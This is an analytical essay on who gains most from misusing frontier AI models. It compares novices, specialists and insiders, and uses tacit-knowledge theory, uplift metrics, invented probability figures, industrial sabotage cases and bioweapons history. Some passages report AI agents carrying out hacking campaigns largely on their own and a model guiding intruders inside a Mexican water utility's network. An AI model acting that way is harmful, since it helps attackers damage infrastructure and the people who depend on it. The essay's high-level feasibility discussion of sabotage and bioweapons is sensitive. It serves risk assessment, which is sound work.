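# How private local knowledge shapes who benefits from frontier model misuse

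## What counts as private local knowledge, and who might hold it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such models learn mostly from published text, such as textbooks, manuals, research papers, computer code and forum threads. Anyone with an account can ask one to explain that material, apply it to a particular problem or, if the model has software tools, carry out some of the work. Misuse means doing this to cause harm, for example by breaking into a network, sabotaging equipment or making a weapon. Developers and governments put a good deal of effort into estimating how much a given model would help someone misuse it.

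Published expertise is only part of what most tasks require. If a model can supply that part to anyone, novices could gain the most from misusing it, because they had the least to begin with. But people who already have the rest, such as an employee of the target or a technician who services its machines, may be able to do more with what the model supplies. Choosing between these views requires being clear about what "the rest" consists of, and people who argue about it tend to conflate several different things.

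### Four kinds of knowledge

Take something harmless, like running the boiler in an old factory.

Published knowledge about boilers includes textbooks on how they work and makers' manuals, which may well be online. A frontier model has probably learned from these documents or similar ones. A boiler engineer has specialist knowledge, the understanding of a field or type of equipment that takes years to acquire. Much of this is also in print somewhere, but the engineer has absorbed it and knows which parts apply when the pressure drops.

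Private local knowledge consists of facts about a particular site, system or organisation that someone could write down but that are not public. With a boiler, for example, a fitter might have swapped the feed pump for a different make and rerouted a pipe twenty years ago, and nobody corrected the drawings. The left-hand gauge might read low, and the night shift might leave one valve slightly open for a good reason. These facts are easy to understand, but no textbook contains them, and no model could have learned them unless somebody put them online.

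Finally, the operator who has run the boiler since before the pump was installed has tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice. This operator can hear from the burner that something is off, and eases the steam valve open at a rate they could not put into words.

The classic description of local knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument about economic planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Practically everyone has some of this second kind, he wrote, and so has some advantage over everyone else. His examples include a shipper who makes a living from the half-empty journeys of tramp steamers, and anyone who knows of a machine that is not fully used. Hayek also thought that keeping an established plant running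 took constant small adjustments, made in light of things nobody knew the day before, and he rejected the idea that it was more or less mechanical.

Hayek doubted that a central planner could ever gather such knowledge, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and because circumstances keep changing. His argument applies even when the knowledge is easy to express. Whoever knows about the underused machine can say so in a sentence, but nobody has collected such facts, and they go out of date.

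Tacit knowledge is hard to pass on for a different reason, which is that the people who have it can't fully put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), gives the example of a cyclist who stays upright without knowing how, or with a quite wrong idea of how. In that paper, Polanyi also addressed the objection that people must be able to tell their skills because they teach them. He argued that instructions leave a gap, which the pupil has to close by intelligent effort, and that in closing it the pupil discovers something the teacher could not say. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a book, but can't use the list until they learn to apply it at the bedside.

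Private local knowledge can be told, stolen or photographed, whereas tacit knowledge has to be learned through practice. A thief who copies the notebook in the boiler house learns what it records about the feed pump, but not how to hear when something is wrong, as the operator can. The difference matters a great deal for misuse because anything written in a notebook can also be sent to a model, which can combine it with what has been published about boilers.

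The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, convincingly explains why people confuse private local knowledge with deeper kinds of tacit knowledge. Some knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping it secret, or may not have realised what the other person needs to hear. Collins named this relational tacit knowledge. It can be made explicit fairly easily, at least a bit at a time, but until then it seems exactly like the deeper kinds, because the only way to get it is to spend time with someone who has it. Collins saw this among scientists learning to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s, and concluded much later that a lot of their "tacit" knowledge had been relational. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* separates it from somatic tacit knowledge, which covers things that bodies do, such as balancing on a bicycle, and from collective tacit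 knowledge, which people get by belonging to a society. Private local knowledge is almost entirely relational.

AI developers also use "tacit" loosely. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting" in biology. Its tacit questions should be obscure to anybody outside the field, because answering them means tracking down the people who wrote the papers or knowing the right people. By Collins's standard, that is relational knowledge. Any fact that fits into a multiple-choice question has already been put into words. Every model OpenAI tested scored above 63%, its baseline for an 80th-percentile PhD-level expert, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Those scores are good evidence that models contain a lot of obscure specialist knowledge, but much weaker evidence about practical laboratory skill.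 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is closer to Polanyi. It treats tacit knowledge as practical expertise that people usually build only through hands-on laboratory work, and concludes that AI systems can provide some kinds of it.

The boundary between tacit knowledge and private local knowledge can also move. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can work from what experts do, rather than what they say about it, and can describe the pattern behind their decisions in words that help novices. Polanyi similarly accepted that motion studies could identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, though he insisted that such studies were always incomplete. But the language models need a record of the expert at work, which for the boiler would be years of logged valve settings stored on the factory's own computer. Tacit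 knowledge extracted this way would therefore be private local knowledge when it was first written down.

### Novices, specialists and insiders

People who might misuse a model differ in their knowledge and their access, and having one does not always mean having the other. A novice has little or no training in the relevant field. A specialist has that training and knows the type of system, but has no inside position at the target. An insider has, or once had, authorised access to the target, along with the knowledge that came with it.

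Researchers define "novice" differently, and often require more training than a reader might guess. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, required its chemistry non-experts to have completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject. They could be partway through a degree in the subject but could not have finished it. The study's results for chemistry "non-experts" therefore apply to people with some relevant college education. The nuclear part had no minimum.

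It is not always clear whether people who have left an organisation, or were never quite on its staff, count as insiders. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources". This includes former employees, contractors, vendors, cleaners, repair staff and people who develop the organisation's products. The same page gives a second definition, for CISA's own department, in which the threat is that an insider will use authorised access to do harm. A former employee who no longer has access may not fit that definition, however much they remember. Working from home makes the distinction even less clear. CISA's revised guide of September 2026 has more on how remote and hybrid work change an organisation's control over access, according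 to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

With the boiler, the simple and the mixed cases look like this:

| Who | Knows boilers | Knows this boiler | Has a feel for it | Can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Barely | No | No | No |
| Specialist | Yes | No | For the type only | No |
| Insider: the operator | Yes, perhaps with gaps in theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insider: a payroll clerk | No | Bits of gossip | No | As far as the badge allows |
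| Former operator | Yes | As it was on the last day | Yes, if rusty | Not unless someone forgot to cancel the badge |
| Contractor | Usually | The parts they worked on | Some | During the job |
| Outsider with stolen documents | Varies | Whatever is on paper | No | No |
| Outsider who has recruited an employee | Varies | Whatever the employee can tell | Only the employee has it | Through the employee |

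An insider need not be an expert. The payroll clerk, for example, is an insider at the factory but a novice about boilers. A model could give the clerk the engineering but not the location of the rerouted pipe, though the clerk is well placed to find that out by asking. The outsiders in the last two rows have no position at the target and get private local knowledge by theft or bribery. CISA calls the arrangement with a recruited employee a "collusive threat" and notes that cybercriminals frequently do the recruiting. Theft and bribery work only because private local knowledge can be passed on. Neither gives the outsider the operator's feel for the boiler, although a recruited operator can also do the hands-on work.

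### Uplift, and compared with what

The usual measure of what someone gains from a model is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the other resources they would have had. Uplift depends heavily on those other resources. If a model gives a new hire a correct procedure for lighting the boiler, but the same procedure hangs on the boiler-house wall, the uplift may be zero.

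Researchers therefore need a comparison group. The standard design is a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns people to do a task with or without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a third arm in which the model works alone, to catch cases where the person merely relays the model's output.

It is harder to settle what the group without the model should have instead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, describes basic internet access as the common choice, but warns that search engines now have AI built in, so this group may be getting help from AI anyway. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of these studies and found that practice varied widely. Some gave the comparison group only a search engine or other non-AI tools,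 while others provided human experts or different software. The choice determines what the model's help is measured against. Internet access alone is a fair approximation of what a novice or an outside specialist would otherwise have, but a poor one for an employee, who can also consult workplace files and colleagues.

How much risk a new model appears to add also depends on the date of the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. Almost any new model adds little risk compared with last month's models, but these small increases can accumulate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to the frog in slowly heating water.

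The term "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who apply it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, with the UK's AI Safety Institute, which ties uplift studies to what bad actors might do. OpenAI has used the term for improvement from one version of a model to the next, with no human in the comparison. Paskov and colleagues also call the name a misnomer, since some studies find no gain.

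If *H* is how well a person does without the model and *A* is how well the same person does with it, the relative gain is *A*/*H* and the absolute gain is *A* − *H*. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparison between tasks scored in different units. A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. When *H* is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign that someone incapable has become capable and that the case needs the closest scrutiny.

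Relative gain seems reasonable as an alarm, but it is a bad way to decide who gains most. If an apprentice could never have lit the boiler alone but manages it once in a thousand attempts with a model, the relative gain is infinite, yet the apprentice still almost always fails. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a modest relative gain for someone who was already likely to succeed can add more expected harm than an enormous relative gain for someone who was unlikely to.

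Neither measure works if the task is badly chosen. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of ceiling effects, where experts already do the test task almost perfectly and so have no room to improve, even if the model could help them on a harder one. If the task is to light a well-documented modern boiler, only novices can show a gain. If the task is to restart the old one after a breakdown, with the wrong drawings, novices may fail with or without the model, and any gain will be among people who already knew something.

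## The case that insiders and specialists gain most

The case that insiders and specialists gain most from a model starts from the claim that a serious attack takes several ingredients at once, and that anyone missing one will probably fail. In the same way, restarting an old boiler after a breakdown takes an understanding of boilers, facts about that particular one and some practice. A model makes one ingredient, published expertise, easy for everyone to get. Attackers then differ mainly in the ingredients that are still scarce, so the insiders and specialists who already have those gain the most. The same reasoning would favour a weapons developer with prior expertise over someone starting from nothing.

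### Why one missing ingredient is enough

Economists call two things complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with left and right shoes. A bottleneck is the input in shortest supply, which limits the result however much there is of everything else. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) provides the standard model of production with both features. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the launch-day temperature. Kremer developed the model to explain differences in pay and productivity, not attacks, but the same structure applies to them.

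In the model, making a product takes *n* tasks. Each worker has a quality *q* between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. In the simplest case, *q* is just the chance of getting the task right. Leaving aside equipment and scale, expected output is proportional to

*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Because the qualities multiply, a zero in any task makes the whole product zero, and an improvement in one task is worth more when the other tasks are done well. Raising one worker's quality by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the product if the other qualities multiply to 0.9, but only 0.002 if they multiply to 0.02. Kremer concludes that firms with strong workers in all the other tasks value a strong worker in the last one most and will bid the most for them. The argument about misuse is the same, with a frontier model in place of that last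 worker. It implies that the people who benefit most are those who already have everything else they need.

Kremer also rules out substituting quantity for quality within a single run of the process. Two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one, and a novice can't make up for not knowing the plant by learning more boiler theory. But a firm can repeat the whole process as many times as it likes, and so can a novice.

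Gold mining provides some evidence for this pattern. Clancy's *Do Prediction Technologies Help Novices or Experts More?* describes a study by Nagaraj of gold exploration after 1972, when cheap satellite photographs of the Earth's surface became available. The photographs helped mining companies guess where gold might be, but not deal with environmental rules, labour law or local legal institutions, which established companies already had experience with. Where those obstacles were worst, established companies found more gold once satellites had photographed an area, and newcomers seem to have gained nothing. Elsewhere both gained. Established companies made more additional discoveries, but newcomers' discoveries grew by a larger proportion because they had been making so few.

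Satellite photographs are very different from frontier models, and mining regulations aren't secret. But in the study, a tool that anyone could buy mainly helped people who could already do the rest of the job.

### An example with invented figures

The figures below are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is general skill multiplied by local knowledge, each on a scale from 0 to 1. General skill covers what a well-trained outsider could know, and local knowledge covers what is specific to the target. The frontier model raises general skill but not local knowledge.

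| Who | General skill, without and with the model | Local knowledge | Chance of success, without and with the model | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.05 → 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.1% → 1.6% | 16 | 1.5 |
| Specialist | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.30 | 18% → 27% | 1.5 | 9 |
| Insider | 0.30 → 0.90 | 0.90 | 27% → 81% | 3 | 54 |

The novice's skill improves the most, but that improvement is multiplied by 0.02. The novice becomes sixteen times as likely to succeed but still fails more than 98% of the time. The insider's chance of success only triples, but this adds 54 percentage points.

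For novices to add more successes than insiders, they would have to make more than 36 attempts for every insider attempt (54 ÷ 1.5). To add more than specialists, they would need only about six for every specialist attempt. Novices could reach the 36-to-1 ratio, since for any given factory, vastly more people have never been inside than work there. Whether they do depends on how many people in each group try, which the example doesn't specify.

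Insiders can also gain the most while novices come to account for a larger share of successful misuse. If novices make ten attempts for every insider attempt, their share of the two groups' successes rises from about 4% without the model to about 16% with it, even though insiders account for most of the added successes. The newcomers to gold mining likewise increased their share of discoveries.

The insider gains so much partly because of local knowledge and partly because their general skill started at just 0.30, which left a lot of room to improve. An insider who was already an expert, at 0.80, would gain 9 points, the same as the specialist. A more careful version of the view is that the most dangerous user is someone who knows the target well and lacks mainly what the model provides, such as a boiler operator who has never written code.

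Adding ingredients that insiders also have makes the view stronger. If physical or network access is a third factor, at 0.1 for the novice and 0.9 for the insider, the novice's gain falls to 0.15 points and the insider's to 48.6. Novices would then need more than 324 attempts for each insider attempt.

The multiplication also affects the incentives for bribery and theft. Suppose a novice recruits an employee, raising the novice's local knowledge from 0.02 to 0.90. Without a model, the novice's chance of success rises from 0.1% to 4.5%. With one, it rises from 1.6% to 72%, so the model makes the employee sixteen times as valuable to the novice. If the view is right, better models should make employees more worth bribing and plant documents more worth stealing, which investigators could look for.

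Multiplying the two ingredients treats them as independent, just as Kremer assumes that one worker's mistakes are unrelated to another's. In practice, the ingredients affect each other. A specialist knows which facts about a plant are worth finding out, and someone who knows the plant can tell when the model is wrong. Clancy describes something similar in drug research. Tranchero found that about 85% of reported gene-disease associations failed to replicate in later studies. Companies in general filed more patent applications after these false leads, but companies that had already published research on the gene did not. If the same is true of attackers, insiders would gain more from the same model than the table shows.

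Other assumptions probably overstate the insider's advantage. The table covers a single attempt, but a novice can keep trying. Fifty independent attempts at 1.6% give a 55% chance of at least one success, compared with about 5% without the model. Fifty attempts on the same plant would hardly be independent, because the same missing fact would spoil all of them, but attempts on fifty different plants might be. A novice can also look for the easiest target anywhere, whereas the insider's 0.90 applies to one workplace. The example also treats every success as equally harmful and assumes that the model doesn't change who decides to try.

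The conclusion depends most on the 0.02 value for local knowledge. Some attacks need very little knowledge of the particular target. If local knowledge were 0.90 for everybody, the novice would gain 67.5 points and the insider 54, which would reverse the conclusion.

### A wrecked refrigeration plant and malware that never worked

Attacks on industrial equipment are a reasonable place to look for this pattern, because the equipment varies so much and most hackers have never worked with it. *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2026) is a quarterly review by the Russian company Kaspersky's industrial security team. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a capable group that tries to stay inside a victim's network.) Most of its roughly forty entries concern espionage, fraud or extortion through ordinary office computers. Only a handful involve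 operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Two of those, both aimed at Israel, had very different outcomes.

In May 2026, refrigeration engineers went to a food plant where the cold rooms were getting warmer. They expected a mechanical fault, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, but found that somebody had reprogrammed the controls and locked them out. They got the older of the plant's two refrigeration systems running again that night. The newer one took days because the attack had destroyed three compressors and released the refrigerant into the air. The replacement compressors didn't match the originals, so the engineers also had to rework much of the system. Profero, the security firm that handled the response, attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, which it describes as a persona directed by the Iranian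 state. Kaspersky ICS CERT was surprised by the attackers' "considerable understanding" of how industrial refrigeration works and fails.

The other case is ZionSiphon, malware that the security company Darktrace described in April. It was apparently meant to sabotage water treatment and desalination plants, but an error in its check for the right target makes it delete itself. Darktrace thought a working copy could do significant damage. The industrial security company Dragos disagreed. In *ZionSiphon*, Dragos described the malware as a poor attempt to generate an industrial weapon with a language model, by someone with "little to no knowledge" of desalination, and concluded that it would fail even if somebody corrected the targeting. The files and programs it looks for do not exist and were probably the model's guesses. Dragos estimated that a working version would take months of research,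 some of it on the specific victim, and probably a break-in to collect the information.

If Dragos is right, ZionSiphon is about as close as a real case gets to the novice's row in the table. A model could write code on request, but neither the model nor the author had information about what a real plant's computers contained. The model produced plausible names instead, and the author either couldn't tell they were wrong or never checked. Someone who had worked at such a plant probably would have noticed.

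Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues more generally that sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but knowing which commands will ruin the machine takes engineering knowledge. That would explain why many people want to sabotage industrial plants and few manage it. Dragos counts fewer than ten publicly known pieces of malware that can threaten industrial control systems, according to CyberScoop's *Dragos*, which fits the idea that something attackers need is scarce.

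But the article goes too far when it calls domain knowledge "the whole distance between those outcomes". Kaspersky blames ZionSiphon's crude state on careless and immature developers rather than on ignorance of water treatment. Help Net Security also argues that the code for spreading between computers worked and only the industrial part was missing, but Dragos found errors in the spreading code too. If Dragos is right, whoever wrote the malware also lacked ordinary programming skill, even with a model's help. They may not have been attackers at all. Nozomi Networks, another industrial security firm, concludes in *ZionSiphon* that the malware is probably a mock-up or a non-working demonstration, though it agrees that whoever made it had a limited understanding of industrial plants. A state-directed group also presumably has more time, money and patience than whoever wrote ZionSiphon. With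 so many differences between the two cases, nobody can say how much of the outcome was due to knowledge of the machinery.

Neither case shows an insider at work. The accounts of the food plant describe an intrusion from outside and mention no employee, and whoever wrote ZionSiphon seems never to have been inside a desalination plant. The attackers on the food plant demonstrably had specialist knowledge of refrigeration. The contrast therefore gives some support to the idea that specialists do better than novices, but it doesn't support the further claim that insiders do better than specialists.

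Refrigeration also provides a counterexample. On one night in October 2026, attackers interfered with refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets. In early November the same thing happened to shops in several other European countries, and ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) described officials scrambling to understand it. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) judged the method "trivial" and within reach of anyone who came across the systems, because their owners had secured them so poorly. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, two pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility, and Romania's cybersecurity director did not suspect a state.

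Spoiling food is easier than destroying compressors, and the same method evidently worked in hundreds of shops, so local knowledge was hardly a bottleneck. That doesn't make novices with models the main danger to supermarkets, because a model adds little to anyone's chance of carrying out a trivial attack. The complements argument applies to hard attacks and to targets that differ from one another.

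### What if the model can find the missing ingredient?

The view's main weakness is its assumption that the model cannot supply or discover the scarce ingredient.

That assumption already looks doubtful for specialist knowledge. The food plant attackers' knowledge of refrigeration was engineering knowledge, which is available in textbooks. Kaspersky ICS CERT expects AI tools to close the gap between today's ordinary attackers and the experts of the past before long. It reasons that industrial companies are bringing more and more of their technical problems to public models, which accumulate knowledge of the field as a result. That would require developers to train their models on what those companies type in, and the review offers no evidence that they do. Even without that data, models can learn a good deal of refrigeration engineering from published sources.

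Private local knowledge is harder to get, but an outsider can steal it and give it to a model, as with the notebook in the boiler house. The same review describes attackers who stole project files from industrial controllers at critical infrastructure in the United States. These files record how engineers have programmed the equipment at a site. An AI agent, which is a model that takes a series of actions with software tools and decides what to do next from the results, might also find the information itself once inside a network. At the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, a model pointed intruders towards the industrial side of the network, but they failed to get into it.

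When scarce knowledge becomes widely available, the people who already had it gain least. Clancy reports that when scientists published maps of the mutations found in particular cancers, companies that probably had similar data of their own responded only about 40% as strongly as companies that probably didn't. Insiders would likewise gain least if agents became good at learning about a site.

In the invented example, if an agent raised the novice's local knowledge from 0.02 to 0.40 and did nothing more for the insider, the novice's chance of success with the model would rise from 1.6% to 32%. The insider would still gain more from each attempt, but novices would add more successes overall if they made two attempts for every one by an insider. Without the agent, they would need to make more than 36.

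## The case that novices gain most, and the doubt that either gains much

People who expect novices to gain most focus on who can do something with a model that they could not do without it. A model that explains how to break into a badly run network changes little for a skilled intruder, who could already do it, but it could change a lot for someone who has never written code. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, the host argued that a tool adds little danger if it mainly helps the ten people who could already make a biological weapon. The host said the people to worry about are those who could succeed only with the tool.

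OpenAI took much the same view of GPT-4 in 2023. In its safety document for the model, quoted in *El desinterés y la exageración confunden los riesgos reales*, the company judged that the information would be most useful to people without access to formal scientific training.

### The argument from numbers

Novices also vastly outnumber everybody else, so a small gain for many people can add more harm than a large gain for a few. Suppose a group makes *n* attempts without a model, each with chance *p* of success, and *n*′ attempts with one, each with chance *p*′. The model adds *n*′*p*′ − *np* successes on average.

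In the invented example, a model raised the novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1.6% and the specialist's from 18% to 27%. If 1,000 novices and 10 specialists make one attempt each, the model adds 15 successes by novices and about one by specialists. If another 1,000 novices try because of the model, the novices' successes rise from 1 to 32, and about half of the increase comes from the added novices. The biosecurity researcher Sandbrink (2023) warned in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that if AI assistants make a laboratory feat seem more achievable, more people may attempt it, and one of them may succeed.

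Many targets can also be attacked without inside knowledge. Thousands of organisations run the same commercial software, with published documentation, and an attacker who wants money rather than a particular victim can choose among them. For these targets, everyone's local knowledge is close to 0.90, the level at which the novice gained more in the invented figures. The task must still be hard enough for a model's help to matter, and the attack on French supermarkets apparently wasn't. The view that novices gain most is therefore most plausible for tasks that are too hard for novices alone but documented well enough for them to do with a model's help.

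However, experts who could already act can still gain by making more attempts. Someone who succeeds 95% of the time can improve their success rate by at most 5 percentage points, but the number of attempts has no similar limit. A skilled intruder who managed one break-in a week might manage ten if agents did the routine work, so *n*′ can rise for experts too.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

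Sandbrink's paper separated two kinds of AI. Language models would mainly let more people do what some people could already do. Biological design tools, which developers train on biological data to help design proteins or other biological agents, would mainly let skilled groups make something more harmful than was possible before. Together, the two might let many more people cause that greater harm.

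Sandbrink thought a language model could do more for a beginner than a search engine because it can combine many sources, explain things at a non-expert's level and raise points that the user didn't know to ask about. The last probably matters most to novices, who often don't know what to ask.

But Sandbrink's historical examples fit the specialist view at least as well. He suggested that a chatbot might have helped Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. The cult's lead scientist had a PhD in virology but apparently misunderstood something basic about the agent he was working on. Sandbrink's other examples are a microbiologist working for al-Qaeda and the researchers in Iraq's state programme. All of them had scientific training but lacked particular pieces of knowledge, so under the complements argument they would be expected to gain a lot.

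General models have since blurred Sandbrink's distinction. He expected that language models would let people operate design tools in ordinary language, and might eventually outperform those tools. By July 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) was treating the combination of general agents and specialised tools as a separate risk to assess. Agents also have many more tools to use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

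A single system that can both explain the basics and operate specialised tools may help beginners and experts in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that AI was lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons for both groups.

### Sophisticated attacks without sophisticated attackers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes the most direct recent statement of the novice view, saying that sophisticated hacking attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". It argues that ambitious operations used to need many skilled people and purpose-built tools, which mostly only states and well-funded groups could assemble, but that models now supply much of that labour and build the tools. In November 2025 Anthropic had described a suspected state-sponsored group whose AI agents carried out attacks largely on their own.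 It has since seen the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, and anyone can download software that does something similar. Investigators therefore can't infer from a sophisticated attack that a sophisticated group was behind it.

Anthropic also contradicts the idea that obscurity protects a target. It says that models make unusual configurations easy to understand and exploit, and that attackers often don't understand the systems they have entered and leave the details to the model. If that is right, agents are already finding some private local knowledge for themselves. But an agent inside the network can read a configuration because it is stored on a computer, while a plant operator's good reason for leaving a boiler valve slightly open may not be recorded anywhere.

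Anthropic's evidence supports a narrower claim than its headline. The company picked its most notable cases and says they aren't typical, and the claim that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is its own judgement. More importantly, a campaign can need fewer people without needing less skill. One experienced hacker whose agents replace a team of ten would fit most of Anthropic's reasoning as well as a beginner. In the report's section on conventional weapons, the people developing them already had expertise in the hardware.

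The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation published in June, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing attackers with defenders. Attackers need to find only one way in, and AI can help them find weaknesses or deceive employees faster and in fewer steps. Defenders have to protect everything, coordinate several teams and avoid breaking systems that people rely on, which is harder to speed up. It therefore predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term and lower both the cost and the expertise needed for a sophisticated operation. Co-author Nadya Bliss went further in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), saying that launching a sophisticated attack used to take a pretty sophisticated attacker, but "now that is no longer true".

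But the National Academies acknowledge that there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI can do in cyber attacks. Their argument is good evidence that attacking is getting easier, but it is little evidence of who benefits most, because it gets easier for skilled attackers too.

The consultation's long-run outlook is more hopeful, partly because of local knowledge. It predicts that AI-run defences will work better the more clearly defenders can see their own systems, and that attackers would struggle to get the same view. This advantage would shrink if agents could learn everything important about a network from outside, and an employee who turned against the organisation might already have that knowledge.

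### The doubt that information was ever the obstacle

Sceptics think both sides overrate information. They mostly discuss biological weapons, for which protocols have been published for decades. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* says that finding instructions "isn't the hard part". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes information as one link in a chain, since nothing harmful happens until somebody makes, tests and releases a physical agent. RAND (2024) found that the language models of the time did not substantially increase the risk from attack planning. Those findings about particular models are out of date, but the physical steps are still necessary whichever model people use.

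The most detailed historical case comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar who interviewed former weapons scientists from the American and Soviet programmes. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she attributed much of the programmes' trouble to intangible factors that affect how people acquire and share knowledge, and found that secrecy made these worse. She recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan took five years to produce an anthrax weapon, even though it had received extensive protocols and samples. The staff made progress only when the weapon's designers came to work beside them, and even then they needed three years of experiments to adapt the process to the site.

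Much of what the plant lacked was local knowledge about the weapon makers' own site rather than a target, so an employee of the intended victim would have been no help. For biological weapons, the people with the scarce knowledge are therefore more likely to be veterans of a weapons programme or experienced laboratory scientists than insiders at a target.

Even good scientists took years to learn weapons work. In the podcast interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that leading Soviet virologists needed about five years, with training from experienced colleagues, and that American scientists who started without such help felt they needed about two decades. She also described asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy, but when she asked him to go through the stages, he thought of something else they would have to know at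 each one, and he decided it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way. Experts who assess what novices could do with a model may make the same mistake, because they don't notice how much of their own knowledge they add to the instructions.

A secret programme also has to keep its members apart, so the person with a problem may never meet the person who could solve it. Such a programme tends to choose people for loyalty rather than competence. According to the same interview, a dentist at one point ran one of the facilities in South Africa's programme.

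Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main objection to the view that novices gain most from AI is that people who need a model's help can't tell when the help is wrong. A laboratory trial described in *Bio hazards* (2026), which found no significant gain for novices, is consistent with this. So is the ZionSiphon malware, if Dragos is right that its author accepted a model's guesses about desalination plants. But how much an error sets a novice back depends on the task. Code that doesn't run usually fails at once, and an agent can try again within seconds, whereas a failed experiment can waste weeks without showing what went wrong. This is a good reason to expect novices to gain more in hacking than in biology.

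### How strong is the barrier?

The failed programmes are strong evidence that making biological weapons is difficult, but weaker evidence about which difficulty matters most. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) debated this in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book. Alexander Montgomery pointed out that the Soviet programme had so many problems that it was a wonder it produced anything useful. That makes it hard to blame any one factor. Jacques Hymans complained that the book never clearly defined success. He noted that an accidental Soviet anthrax leak in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been different, though Ben Ouagrham-Gormley didn't count it as a weapon. She replied that she meant a finished weapon with a working means of delivery, capable of mass casualties. Her evidence therefore shows that such weapons are hard to build,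 but we can infer less from it about smaller or cruder attacks.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who made explosives for a 2011 attack without formal training in chemistry. They also cite past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses, which suggest that much of the work can be put into words. They then identify what a project needs that a model could describe, and report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance in a test case involving a virus.

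Brent and McKelvey's examples make it hard to maintain that nobody could succeed without an apprenticeship, but they don't show that success is likely. We can't tell from one extremist's success how many others gave up. Explosives also avoid what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the special difficulty of biology, which is keeping the material alive. And a person who gets accurate guidance in a conversation may still fail to carry it out. The paper isn't a straightforward defence of the novice view either, since in an earlier version Brent and McKelvey criticised existing tests for overlooking help to both skilled people and non-experts.

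Part of the disagreement is about what "tacit" means. Sandbrink thought that AI assistants could help with undocumented tweaks that someone could put into words, and with knowledge that comes from combining several fields. He thought they would do little for physical skills such as handling a pipette. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that tweaks are only one kind of tacit knowledge, and that some knowledge belongs to a team and largely disappears when the team breaks up.

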